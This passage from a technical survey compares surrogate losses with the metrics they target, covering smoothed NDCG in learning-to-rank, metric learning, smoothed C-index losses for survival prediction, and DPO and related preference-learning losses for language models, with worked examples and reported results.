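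gradient of log p = Σ (1/k) × gradient of pass@k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

Maximising log p is therefore equivalent to maximising a sum of pass@k over every k, with less weight on larger k. Each problem gets a weight of 1/p, which is 10 for Barakat and colleagues' hard problem and 1.16 for the easy one. Sampling N answers cuts the sum off at k = N, and the gradient estimate is then the average of the score function over the correct answers alone. The hard problem still counts almost nine times as much as the easy one, so pass@1 can still fall, but the problems that the model usually gets right no longer drop out of training.

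## Whether a closer surrogate gives a better score, 2010–2026

A model trained with the tighter NDCG bound from the LambdaLoss work fitted its training queries far better than LambdaMART but did slightly worse on new ones. This result counts against an assumption behind much of the work on smoothed metrics, that a loss closer to the metric will give a better value of that metric on new data. Other researchers have tested the assumption by training the same network with different losses.

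### Smoothed NDCG against looser losses

Bruch, Zoghi and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Approximate Metric Optimization in the Age of Deep Neural Networks*, found good evidence that a closer surrogate gives a better score. They trained a deep network with ApproxNDCG, the sigmoid-smoothed NDCG from 2008, on Web30K, a Microsoft dataset of about 30,000 search queries. They trained the same network with RankNet and with ListMLE, which maximises the Plackett–Luce probability of the correct order. Averaged over ten runs, NDCG@10 on new queries was 47.3 for ApproxNDCG, 45.7 for RankNet and 44.9 for ListMLE. NDCG is multiplied by 100 here and in all the search results below. The differences are well outside the margin of error.

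However, they chose the network's size and settings for ApproxNDCG and then reused them for the other two losses. They also found that lowering the temperature τ from 0.2 to 0.025 brought the surrogate much closer to NDCG but did not significantly change the results, which suggests that closeness matters little within a reasonable range.

Google's *Approximate Metric Optimization*, a code example for a ranking library, adds a little evidence on the same side. A linear model trained on smoothed AP reached an AP of 0.595 and an NDCG of 0.659. When trained on smoothed NDCG, it reached an AP of 0.588 and an NDCG of 0.670. Each metric was higher when the model was trained on the smoothed version of that metric, but the example doesn't include a looser loss for comparison.

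In *Are Neural Rankers Still Outperformed by Gradient Boosted Decision Trees?*, Qin, Yan and colleagues (2021) compared eight losses on a standard network, tuning the optimiser, learning rate and temperature separately for each loss. Istella is another web search dataset, with about 21,000 training queries.

| Loss | Web30K, NDCG@1 | Web30K, NDCG@10 | Istella, NDCG@1 | Istella, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
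| Logistic, one item at a time | 47.7 | 48.5 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
| RankNet | 46.1 | 49.0 | 69.1 | 71.8 |
| LambdaRank | 45.9 | 48.9 | 68.2 | 70.9 |
| Softmax | 48.3 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| ApproxNDCG | 49.3 | 49.5 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
| ApproxNDCG with Gumbel noise | 49.5 | 49.8 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| NeuralSort NDCG | 48.7 | 48.8 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| NeuralSort NDCG with Gumbel noise | 49.7 | 50.2 | 71.0 | 71.9 |

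With separate tuning, ApproxNDCG's lead over RankNet at NDCG@10 shrinks to 0.5 points on Web30K, and on Istella ApproxNDCG falls 1.1 points behind. Softmax, which doesn't use NDCG's rank discount, has the best NDCG@10 on both datasets. The smoothed metrics do better at NDCG@1, so they may still be the right choice when only the top result matters. Adding random noise to the scores improved every result for both smoothed losses, even though it takes them further from the NDCG of the sorted list. The table has no error estimates, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

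Results elsewhere are also mixed. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski found that NeuralNDCG, which can approximate NDCG as closely as one likes, performed about as well as LambdaRank. For recommender systems, *Breaking the Top-K Barrier* (2025) describes softmax as more accurate and faster than smoothed NDCG and NeuralSort.

### The loss against everything else

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of loss. In the 2019 experiments, LightGBM's version of LambdaMART reached an NDCG@10 of 51.1 on Web30K, compared with 47.3 for ApproxNDCG. Qin, Yan and colleagues then closed this gap without using a smoothed metric. They kept the softmax loss but took logarithms of the input features, added noise to them, and let the network compare the documents in a list with each other.

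| NDCG@10 | Web30K | Yahoo | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMART (LightGBM) | 51.5 | 78.0 | 76.1 |
| Improved network, softmax | 52.9 | 77.7 | 75.3 |
| Average of several such networks | 53.7 | 78.0 | 76.4 |

On Web30K, the logarithms alone raised the plain softmax network from 47.2 to 50.4. That 3.1-point gain is larger than the 1.9-point gap between the best and worst of the eight losses. *Pretrained Deep Models Outperform GBDTs in Learning-to-Rank Under Label Scarcity* reports that neural networks can also learn from unlabelled data first, another advantage that doesn't come from the ranking loss.

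Image retrieval went through a similar correction. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) examined four years of papers on metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Papers with new losses often reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006 and uses fixed distance thresholds for matching and non-matching pairs. Musgrave and colleagues found that some papers had used stronger networks for the new loss, and many had tuned it on the test set. The old losses also had poor settings, such as a triplet margin of 1 when the best value was around 0.1.

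"A Metric Learning Reality Check" (2020) retested 13 losses with one network, tuned each by cross-validation on the training classes, and averaged ten runs. Newer losses scored little better than older ones. On a dataset of birds, the contrastive loss scored 26.5 on MAP@R and the best loss, from 2018, scored 26.7. MAP@R is a version of mean AP that stops at rank R, the number of images that match the query.

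FastAP is a smoothed average precision, which makes it the loss closest to this metric, but it scored only 23.5. It was also among the weakest losses on cars and products. As with Smooth-AP, the likely reason is the small batch size, 32 images. With batches of 256, FastAP matched the other losses on the bird dataset.

### Why a looser loss can do better

A looser loss is often still tied to the metric. Bruch, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of the Softmax Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, proved that with yes-or-no labels softmax bounds both NDCG and mean reciprocal rank. The case of a single relevant item i shows why:

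softmax loss = log(1 + Σ e^(sⱼ − sᵢ)), summed over the other items j

Every item that scores above i adds more than 1 to the sum, so the bracket is at least i's rank. A loss below log 2 (0.693) therefore guarantees that i ranks first. The bound can be loose. If A were the only relevant item in the four-item example, the bracket would be 3.93, while A's rank is 2.

Looser losses also use information that the metric discards. Suppose one model orders a training pair correctly by a margin of 0.01 and another by a margin of 2. NDCG is the same for both, but a slightly different document could easily reverse the first model's order. The logistic loss is 0.688 for the first and 0.127 for the second, so minimizing it keeps widening the first model's margin even though the order is already correct. With a smoothed metric at a low temperature, this widening stops much earlier. Smoothed NDCG also makes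 little use of badly misordered pairs and pairs far down the list, although these pairs can help a model learn what makes a document relevant when data is limited.

Emine Yilmaz and Stephen Robertson made a similar argument in 2010 about the choice of metric. They proposed that even if users care about only one metric, training on a more informative one may improve results on the first for new queries. In one of their examples, a query has five relevant documents among 20. One search engine puts them at ranks 1, 2, 11, 12 and 13, and another at 8, 9, 18, 19 and 20. Both have a precision of 0.2 in the top ten, so training on that metric would treat them as equal, but their APs are 0.60 and 0.19. The second engine has learned to rank seven irrelevant documents above any relevant one, and documents like those seven may fill the top ten for other queries.

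They tested this with LambdaRank and SoftRank on 2,000 queries from a commercial search engine, with 382 features per document. Training for AP gave higher precision in the top ten on new queries than training for that precision directly. Training for NDCG over the whole list also gave a better NDCG@10 than training for NDCG@10.

The generalisation gap probably explains the result. With two features, when a model needs little data, the choice of training metric made no significant difference. With nine features, the more informative metric lost its advantage once the researchers used all the training data. They also altered the weights of the AP-trained model in 4,600 ways, and no alteration raised precision in the top ten on the training data by more than 0.003. Training for AP therefore seems to have reached a local maximum of precision in the top ten as well.

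Donmez, Svore and Burges found in 2009 that training on the test metric works best when there is enough data. Yilmaz and Robertson's finding is compatible with this, but "enough" may mean more than 30,000 training queries. In their tests with all 382 features, training on the more informative metrics still gave better results with that many.

### Which metrics protect which

Training on one metric to improve another is safe only if a good value of the first rules out a bad value of the second. Pu, Lian and Chen studied this in *Beyond Surrogates*. They define a model's regret on a metric as the amount by which it falls short of the best possible value. The regret transfer from metric A to metric B is then

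Ψ(ε) = the largest regret on B of any model whose regret on A is at most ε

If Ψ(ε) is small whenever ε is small, doing well on A protects B.

| Nearly optimal on | Protects accuracy | Protects AUC | Protects NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | – | No | No |
| AUC | Yes, with the right threshold | – | Weakly on long lists |
| NDCG | Yes, with the right threshold | Yes | – |

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good score on either ranking metric, because accuracy doesn't depend on the order of items on the same side of the threshold. Two items with a 60% and a 90% chance of being relevant both count as positive, whichever one the model scores higher.

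NDCG regret can exceed AUC regret by a much larger factor than the reverse, because only NDCG weights errors by their position in the list. In the earlier example of one relevant item ranked second, with 1,000 irrelevant ones, the NDCG regret is 369 times the AUC regret. Wherever that item ranks, the AUC regret is at most 1.11 times the NDCG regret. When positives are few, Pu, Lian and Chen's general bound on the ratio of NDCG regret to AUC regret grows in proportion to the list's length n, while their bound on the inverse ratio grows only as (log n)².

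For example, suppose a film service ranks 1,002 films for someone who would like two of them, and shows the first ten. An update moves the two films as follows:

| | Ranks of the two films | AUC | NDCG | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 and 202 | 0.900 | 0.693 | 0.613 |
| After | 12 and 102 | 0.945 | 0.257 | 0 |

AUC rises because one good film climbs past 100 others, while the other good film drops below only 11. But the film that dropped was the only good one the viewer used to see, and it is now out of view.

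A low regret on a metric that covers more of the list also limits the regret on one that covers less. If a query has at least ten relevant items, an NDCG@10 regret of 0.01 limits the NDCG@1 regret to 0.045. A low NDCG@1 regret puts no similar limit on NDCG@10, because NDCG@1 depends only on the item in first place. Even when there is a limit, it only restricts how bad the second metric can be, so the two don't always improve together. *Breaking the Top-K Barrier* found that improving NDCG over the whole list sometimes lowered NDCG@K, the version cut off at rank K.

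The theory also assumes that AUC and NDCG have the same best ranking, which isn't true of the earlier "jaguar" query, where one page's relevance depends on another's.

Pu, Lian and Chen's test on real data fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. On a million film ratings, a model trained with a pairwise loss of the same form as RankNet's had an AUC of 0.9212 and an NDCG@10 of 0.235. ListNet, which uses a softmax loss, had an AUC of 0.9207 and an NDCG@10 of 0.243. The difference in AUC is tiny, and the paper gives no error estimates.

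### Whether the loss shows how training is going

A closer surrogate might be useful even if it doesn't improve the final metric, because engineers can learn more about the model from its value. *Value-Monotonicity Matters* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested this on survival prediction, which ranks patients by how soon an event such as death or a cancer's return is likely. The usual metric is the concordance index, or C-index, the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the earlier event has the higher risk score. Some patients leave a study before having an event, so a pair is comparable only if the earlier of its two times is an observed event.

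Most survival models train on a likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the observed outcomes. Chen and colleagues compared several such losses with a smoothed C-index:

loss = average of σ(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/τ) over comparable pairs, where i has the earlier event and τ = 0.1

The experiments used 18 datasets of clinical records, scans and tissue slides, and only the loss changed. For each dataset, the rank correlation between the fall in validation loss and the rise in validation C-index was measured over the second half of training. A correlation of 1 means that every fall in the loss came with a rise in the C-index. The table compares the smoothed loss with the Cox loss, the standard likelihood in this field.

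| Data | C-index, smoothed | C-index, Cox | Correlation, smoothed | Correlation, Cox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sets of clinical and genetic records | 0.785 | 0.781 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Four sets of tissue slides | 0.671 | 0.679 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Head and neck scans | 0.626 | 0.611 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Liver scans | 0.607 | 0.586 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Brain scans (UCSF) | 0.691 | 0.683 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Brain scans (UPenn) | 0.634 | 0.610 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

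Another likelihood loss beat the smoothed one on the head and neck scans and the UCSF brain scans, and Chen and colleagues consider the C-index results a tie overall. The correlations were very different, ranging from −0.11 to 0.53 across all the competing losses.

This happens because the Cox likelihood depends on the scale of the scores, while the C-index, like NDCG, does not. Chen and colleagues proved that almost any set of scores can be rescaled to lower the Cox loss without changing the order of any pair. On 800 simulated patients, rescaling alone moved the Cox loss between 5.7 and 14.2. Late in training, when the order has mostly settled, much of the change in the loss comes from changes in scale. A squared hinge loss on pairs, which also depends on the size of the margins, reached a similar C-index to the smoothed loss but had a correlation of only about 0.4. Sensitivity to margins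 may help a model generalise, but it makes the loss a poor measure of how well the model ranks patients.

They then measured how choosing a model by its validation loss instead of its validation C-index affects its test C-index. Training saves a copy of the model after each pass through the data. The selection regret is the test C-index of the copy with the best validation C-index, minus that of the copy with the best validation loss. For the smoothed loss, it did not exceed 0.011 on any dataset. For the other losses it was usually small, but it reached 0.08 for DeepHit, which combines a likelihood with a ranking term, and 0.11 for TripleSurv, which adds a different pairwise term.

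Part of this result follows from how the smoothed loss is defined. At a low temperature, it is nearly one minus the C-index, although, like smoothed NDCG, it still varies somewhat with the scale of the scores. Computing a validation loss already requires running the model on the validation patients, and counting correctly ordered pairs from those scores adds little work. This weakens Chen and colleagues' argument that the smoothed loss saves computation by avoiding repeated C-index calculations when training on large medical images. An engineer who prefers a likelihood loss can therefore usually keep it for training and choose the final model by the C-index.

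## Preference agreement as a training loss, 2023–2026

Developers optimize preference agreement through a surrogate, the logistic loss that RankNet applied to search results. They train reward models with it and, since 2023, have also used it to train policies directly. A policy assigns probabilities to responses instead of scores, and there are two reasonable ways to rank responses using those probabilities. Training can improve agreement under one ranking and barely change it under the other.

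### From Bradley–Terry to DPO

The loss comes from a model of human choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response y to a prompt a hidden reward r(y), and assumes that raters prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability

P = σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

A reward difference of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer the first response, and a difference of 3 means that 95% do. A reward model learns r by minimising −log P over the recorded choices, which is RankNet's loss. Mohri and Zhong (2026) show in *Mind the Gap* that this loss is lowest at the true rewards if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model can represent r. Ordering responses by their true rewards also maximises preference agreement, so under these assumptions there is no statistical gap between the loss and the metric.

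In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the policy to earn high rewards while staying close to a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before preference training. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 how to skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), follows from a short derivation:

1. RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's.
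2. The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's reference probability π_ref(y) by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.
3. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt.
4. The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the Bradley–Terry loss needs only the policy and the reference model.

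The result is

DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)))

The quantity β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the response's implicit reward. It measures how much training has changed the response's probability. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.693, whichever response the model already favours.

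### Falling loss, wrong order

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often tuned models give the preferred response in a pair the higher probability. Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and other widely used models did so less than 60% of the time on common preference datasets. One of these, UltraFeedback, required a model to put four responses in exactly the right order, which is much harder than ordering a pair. But on pairs from the AlpacaFarm validation set, four tuned models still scored only 40% to 42%, worse than guessing. Part of the reason is that raters tend to prefer longer responses, and longer texts have lower probabilities. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised the scores to 53% or 54%.

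Chen and colleagues also worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of raters prefers y⁺, the ideal policy for both DPO and RLHF satisfies

π(y⁺)/π(y⁻) = π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

For a typical β, such a policy would order between 73% and 99% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly, depending on the model and on whether the log-probabilities are divided by length. The real models scored 19 to 59 percentage points lower. The ideal figures may be somewhat too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as nearly certain even if few people voted.

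The loss can fall while a pair stays in the wrong order. Suppose, for example, that β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50.

| | Preferred | Rejected | DPO loss | Order by implicit reward | Order by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −60 | −50 | 0.693 | Tied | Wrong |
| Partly trained | −56 | −54 | 0.371 | Right | Wrong |
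| Trained further | −70 | −75 | 0.201 | Right | Right |

By the second row the loss has nearly halved, but the policy still gives the rejected response about seven times the probability of the preferred one. Chen and colleagues proved that the policy ranks the preferred response higher only once the pair's loss is at most log(1 + e^(−βc)), where c is the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the preferred one. Here c is 10, so the loss must fall to 0.313. If c were 50, it would have to fall to 0.007. A gap this large need not reflect a strong preference for the wrong answer, because it can come from a difference in length. If tokens have an average log-probability of −1, ten extra tokens in the preferred response make c 10.

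Real training runs behave similarly. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. When validation loss reached its minimum, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked in the wrong order. The loss had fallen mostly because margins widened on pairs that were already in the right order. The share of correctly ordered pairs rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit, so training long enough to close the optimisation gap would have widened the generalisation gap.

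Perfect training can also leave a pair in the wrong order. With β = 0.1 and c = 10, the ideal policy reverses the reference model's order only if more than 73% of raters prefer y⁺. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain this by comparing DPO with the hinge loss. As β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches a hinge loss whose target margin is the reference model's log-probability gap. In this example the target is −10, so any policy that favors the wrong response less strongly than the reference model does meets it.

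DPO and RLHF have the same formula for the ideal policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two methods do equally well with unlimited data if their models can represent the true reward and the best policy, and their proof puts no such condition on the reference model. Yang and colleagues conclude that the methods pursue different objectives when the reference model is this far off, but the wrong order is better understood as a result of staying close to the reference model, which affects RLHF too.

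As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose adding a margin to the loss. The margin grows with 1/π_ref(y), which is about 5 × 10²¹ for a log-probability of −50, so it needs a tiny multiplier or some other rescaling. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with this loss and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of real user questions. The model's win rate was 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO, a 2024 method with a fixed margin and no reference model. Its 90% confidence interval overlaps SimPO's but not DPO's.

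### Two kinds of agreement, and the win rate

DPO's loss is a surrogate for agreement measured by implicit reward, and the partly trained model in the example already agrees by that measure. The 60% finding is about likelihood agreement, a different metric, so a low value doesn't show that the loss fails as a surrogate for implicit-reward agreement. Chen and colleagues consider likelihood agreement more important in practice because users receive text sampled from the policy's probabilities, and sampling doesn't use the implicit reward.

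The probability of one exact text is a doubtful measure of preference. When an answer can be phrased well in many ways, each phrasing may be less probable than a stock reply that the model almost always words the same way. Chen and colleagues themselves don't recommend likelihood agreement as a measure of quality.

Both kinds of agreement are measured on a fixed set of responses, but users care about what the model itself writes. Developers usually measure the quality of that writing by the win rate, the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the model's response to another model's. Chen and colleagues tracked the win rate of their Pythia model on 500 training prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Early in training, the win rate and likelihood agreement rose together. As the model moved further from the reference model, agreement kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test data was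 still falling while the win rate dropped, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the drop.

Chen and colleagues then trained versions of the model in which the reference term in the loss had from zero to twice its normal weight. Agreement and win rate moved together more closely when the reference model had more influence. They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages writing abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

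The last row of the example shows one way this could happen. Both orders are right and the loss is at its lowest, but the preferred response is now about 22,000 times less probable than it was at the start. The lost probability has gone to other texts, which raters may never have compared. Several research groups have seen DPO lower the probability of both responses in this way. The win-rate result comes from one fairly small model and one dataset.

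### Guarantees for realistic model classes

Classical consistency assumes that a model can represent any scoring function. Mohri and Zhong asked what the logistic loss guarantees for a restricted class of models, which they call H. An H-consistency bound has the form

shortfall in agreement ≤ Γ(excess loss)

Both quantities compare a model with the best one in H, apart from correction terms that are zero in the case below. The bound is useful if Γ shrinks to zero along with the excess loss. Mohri and Zhong proved that no such Γ exists for some classes, using a single pair of responses:

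1. Choose two responses so similar that no model in H can separate their scores by more than ε.
2. Let this pair be the entire dataset, with raters always preferring the second response.
3. Some model in H orders the pair correctly, so the best possible agreement is 100%. The loss of that model is still at least log(1 + e^(−ε)), which is 0.688 for ε = 0.01.
4. A model that scores everything zero has a loss of 0.693. The proof breaks ties in favour of the first response, so this model's agreement is 0%.
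5. The excess loss is only about 0.005 and vanishes as ε shrinks, but the shortfall stays at 100 percentage points.

The paper's abstract describes this as driving the loss to zero while the error stays high. In the proof, however, the loss stays near 0.69, and only its excess over the best achievable value goes to zero. A loss close to zero guarantees good agreement, because each misordered pair contributes at least 0.693, so an average loss of 0.1 means that at most about 14% of pairs are misordered.

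The counterexample is a worst case over all possible datasets. If near-tied pairs made up 1% of a dataset, this construction could lower agreement by at most one percentage point. Users would seldom notice if two near-synonyms were ranked in the wrong order, but two solutions that differ by a single digit can also be hard for a model to distinguish and yet differ greatly in value.

The proof also requires the limit ε to hold for every model in H at once. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models meet this condition because they compute continuous functions, but the continuity of each model doesn't guarantee a limit shared by all of them. If a network orders the pair correctly by any margin, multiplying its scores by 1,000 multiplies the margin by the same factor. A class that allows unlimited scaling therefore has no such limit, and the theorem covers only models with some bound on their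 weights or outputs.

Mohri and Zhong use the same scaling argument to prove that driving the DPO loss to zero puts every pair in the right order if the dataset is finite, its labels never conflict, and the model can fit them. Human raters do disagree, so the loss can't reach zero on real data, and neither theorem covers most training.

Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to require a margin. If every model in H kept the scores of any two responses at least γ apart, the shortfall in agreement would be at most the excess loss divided by βγ. But a continuous network can't do this and also rank two responses differently for different prompts, because its score difference would have to pass through zero. They therefore put the margin into the loss, which becomes −log σ(m − γ). A pair's loss now falls to 0.693 when m reaches γ, instead of zero.

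The bound for this loss has an added term for margins that the models in H can't reach. In the one-pair example with γ = 1 and β = 1, that term is 0.994, and the full bound allows an error of 100%. The margin can therefore help only with pairs that the model can separate, which excludes the near-tied pair that motivated it.

A fixed margin can also make a model score two responses differently when they mean the same thing. Mohri and Zhong propose SA-DPO, which makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning, measured by comparing embeddings of the two responses. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from AI models, and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly.

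| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with clearly different meanings | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| Responses with similar meanings | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| Most ambiguous fifth | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |

On a second dataset with a Qwen model, SA-DPO beat DPO by about two points. Its responses won 58.5% of comparisons with DPO's, according to PairRM, a small model trained to compare answers.

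The 11-point gain on the most ambiguous pairs is hard to attribute to the new margin. When two responses mean nearly the same thing, the margin is close to zero and the SA-DPO loss is almost identical to DPO's. The gain must come from training on other pairs or from some other difference between the runs. The results on 100 artificial pairs of near-synonyms, where DPO stalled at a loss of 0.170 and SA-DPO reached 0.003, are hard to explain for the same reason.

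In theory, losses that rise more steeply than the logistic loss on badly ordered pairs should also work better. With a required margin of 1 on the HH-RLHF data, final accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for a squared loss and 99.7% for a cubed hinge loss. Human choices are probably too inconsistent for a model to predict 99.7% of new ones, so the last figure is most likely accuracy on the training pairs.

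### DPO as a misspecified estimator

*Mind the Gap* is about pairs that no model in the class can separate, but a restricted policy class can also cause problems when each pair is easy to separate on its own. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) starts from the fact that DPO can learn only the implicit rewards that some policy in its class can produce. With unlimited data, DPO learns the reward whose Bradley–Terry probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears. If no policy in the class can produce the true reward, the learned reward depends on which pairs the raters compared.

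Suppose the true rewards of responses A, B and C are 1, 0 and 2, but the policy has one adjustable number, t, and can produce only the implicit rewards t, 0 and −t. If raters mostly compare A with B, DPO settles near t = 1 and ranks C last, although C is the best response. If they mostly compare B with C, it settles near t = −2 and ranks C first. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions doesn't help, so this is a statistical gap. Even a real policy with billions of weights has far fewer weights than texts it could write.

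A separate reward model can avoid this failure. Shi and colleagues proved that if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy class lacks the ideal policy, RLHF still finds the best policy in the class, while DPO may miss it. In the example, if the reference model gives all three responses the same probability, RLHF chooses a negative t regardless of which pairs the raters compared. But when the reward model is the weaker part, for instance because it is much smaller than the policy, DPO can recover the best policy, while RLHF may learn from a distorted reward. Shi and colleagues compared the methods by average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which doesn't directly measure preference agreement.

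RLHF may also need less data than DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model fitted by searching for a small set of relevant features can reduce the error to about k log d / n. For 10,000 features, ten of them relevant, and 100,000 comparisons, these expressions are about 0.1 and 0.0009, ignoring constant factors. However, this search is usually impractical, and the bound for a more practical method is the square root of the second expression, about 0.03, which makes the advantage much smaller.

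### Training on ranked lists

When each prompt has several ranked responses, researchers can use the list-based losses developed for search. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) introduces OPO, which applies NeuralNDCG to a policy's implicit rewards. A later version of the paper renames the method Permutative Preference Alignment. *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) introduces DRPO, which builds a smoothed NDCG from a differentiable sorting network. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, October 2026) introduces f-RPO, which doesn't use NDCG. In all three papers, AI models supplied the rankings and judged the results.

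| Method and data | Responses per prompt | Who ranked them | Who judged the wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPO, UltraFeedback prompts | 8 | ArmoRM, a reward model | ArmoRM, a second preference model, GPT-4 Turbo |
| DRPO, HH-RLHF prompts | 8 | A DeBERTa reward model | A DeBERTa reward model, GPT-4 |
| DRPO, UltraFeedback | 4 | GPT-4 and other AI models | Standard chat benchmarks |
| f-RPO, UltraFeedback prompts | 5 | Skywork-Reward-V2 | GPT-4.1 mini |

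A policy can raise its win rate under the reward model that ranked its training data by learning that model's quirks, so the other judges provide better evidence. The next table gives percentage win rates for OPO and competing methods against the same model before preference training. The GPT-4 Turbo columns are for AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions.

| Loss | Qwen2 0.5B, preference model | Qwen2 0.5B, GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral 7B, preference model | Mistral 7B, GPT-4 Turbo |
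|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst response only | 60.8 | 58.0 | 71.9 | 74.8 |
| DPO, all pairs | 63.8 | 57.2 | 85.3 | 82.8 |
| Hinge loss, all pairs | 63.3 | 61.0 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| LambdaRank | 62.3 | 58.7 | 85.1 | 86.1 |
| ListMLE | 63.0 | 57.1 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| ApproxNDCG | 61.5 | 58.2 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| NeuralNDCG (OPO) | 64.3 | 61.6 | 85.0 | 87.5 |

For Mistral, using all eight responses instead of two made far more difference than the choice of list loss. OPO beat LambdaRank on AlpacaEval by about 11 instructions, but LambdaRank did slightly better according to the preference model.

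Zhao and colleagues also varied the temperature, τ. Lower values brought NeuralNDCG closer to true NDCG but tended to reduce the win rate, and the best setting was τ = 1. That is a lot of smoothing for implicit rewards, which differ by only 0.8 in the partly trained example. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the win rate fell partly because many of the responses are good and have similar ratings, so a sharp ranking loss lowers the probability of good text, and partly because a close approximation has flat stretches with no gradient. Removing NeuralNDCG's Sinkhorn scaling cut the smaller model's win rate from 64.3% to 57.3%.

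DRPO changes the score as well as the loss. It replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token, adjusted so that a response must beat lower-ranked ones by a margin that grows with the gap in rank. With GPT-4 as the judge, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on the HH-RLHF prompts beat the dataset's preferred response 69.1% of the time. The figure was 63.0% for LiPO, which applies LambdaRank's weights to DPO, and 47.6% for ordinary DPO. With Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, DRPO led LiPO by only 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length, and LiPO was slightly ahead on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark.

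Zhou and colleagues tested the new score and the NDCG loss separately and together on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The baseline used the same sorting network with implicit rewards and a cross-entropy loss that treats errors at every rank alike. Its GPT-4 win rate was 29.0%, compared with 33.1% with the new score, 38.3% with the NDCG loss and 42.8% with both. The uncertainties run from 1.5 to 5.3 points, but the NDCG loss appears to contribute more than the score. The choice of soft sort matters less. PiRank, an earlier smoothed ranking loss, rose from 26.1% to 42.4% with the new score, almost level with DRPO.

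The f-RPO loss raises the implicit rewards of high-ranked responses and lowers those of low-ranked ones without comparing any two directly. In one version, based on total variation (a measure of the difference between distributions), training maximises a weighted sum of σ(implicit reward). For five responses, the weights from highest-ranked to lowest are 0.40, 0.26, 0.07, −0.19 and −0.54.

Haldar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and perfect training, the implicit rewards never reverse the true order. The theorem allows ties, which matter because the best implicit rewards for the total-variation version take only two values, one for good responses and one for bad. A version based on reverse KL divergence can separate responses within each group. The policy's own probabilities follow the true order only if β is also small enough to overcome the reference model's errors. If the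 reference model gives the wrong response a log-probability 10 higher than the right one, and the implicit rewards at β = 1 would differ by 0.5, β can be at most 0.05.

The baselines were PL-DPO, which applies the ListMLE loss to implicit rewards, and Mallows-RCPO, which uses a different probability model of rankings. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates against the untuned base model, as percentages.

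| Base model | f-RPO, total variation | f-RPO, reverse KL | Mallows-RCPO | PL-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 81.2 | 70.1 | 58.8 | 56.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 65.8 | 69.1 | 61.7 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3B | 94.8 | 88.3 | 83.2 | 68.9 |
| Llama 8B | 55.3 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 48.6 |

The total-variation version had the best win rates on three of the four models, even though it has the weakest theoretical guarantee about order. Likelihood agreement improved much less than these win rates might suggest. On a smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of pairs ranked correctly by log-probability per token rose from 51.6% to 56.7% with reverse KL and to 56.2% with total variation. The responses in those pairs came from five other models, and a policy can learn to write better answers without learning to rank other models' responses correctly.

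## From an accurate reward model to a trained policy, 2022–2026

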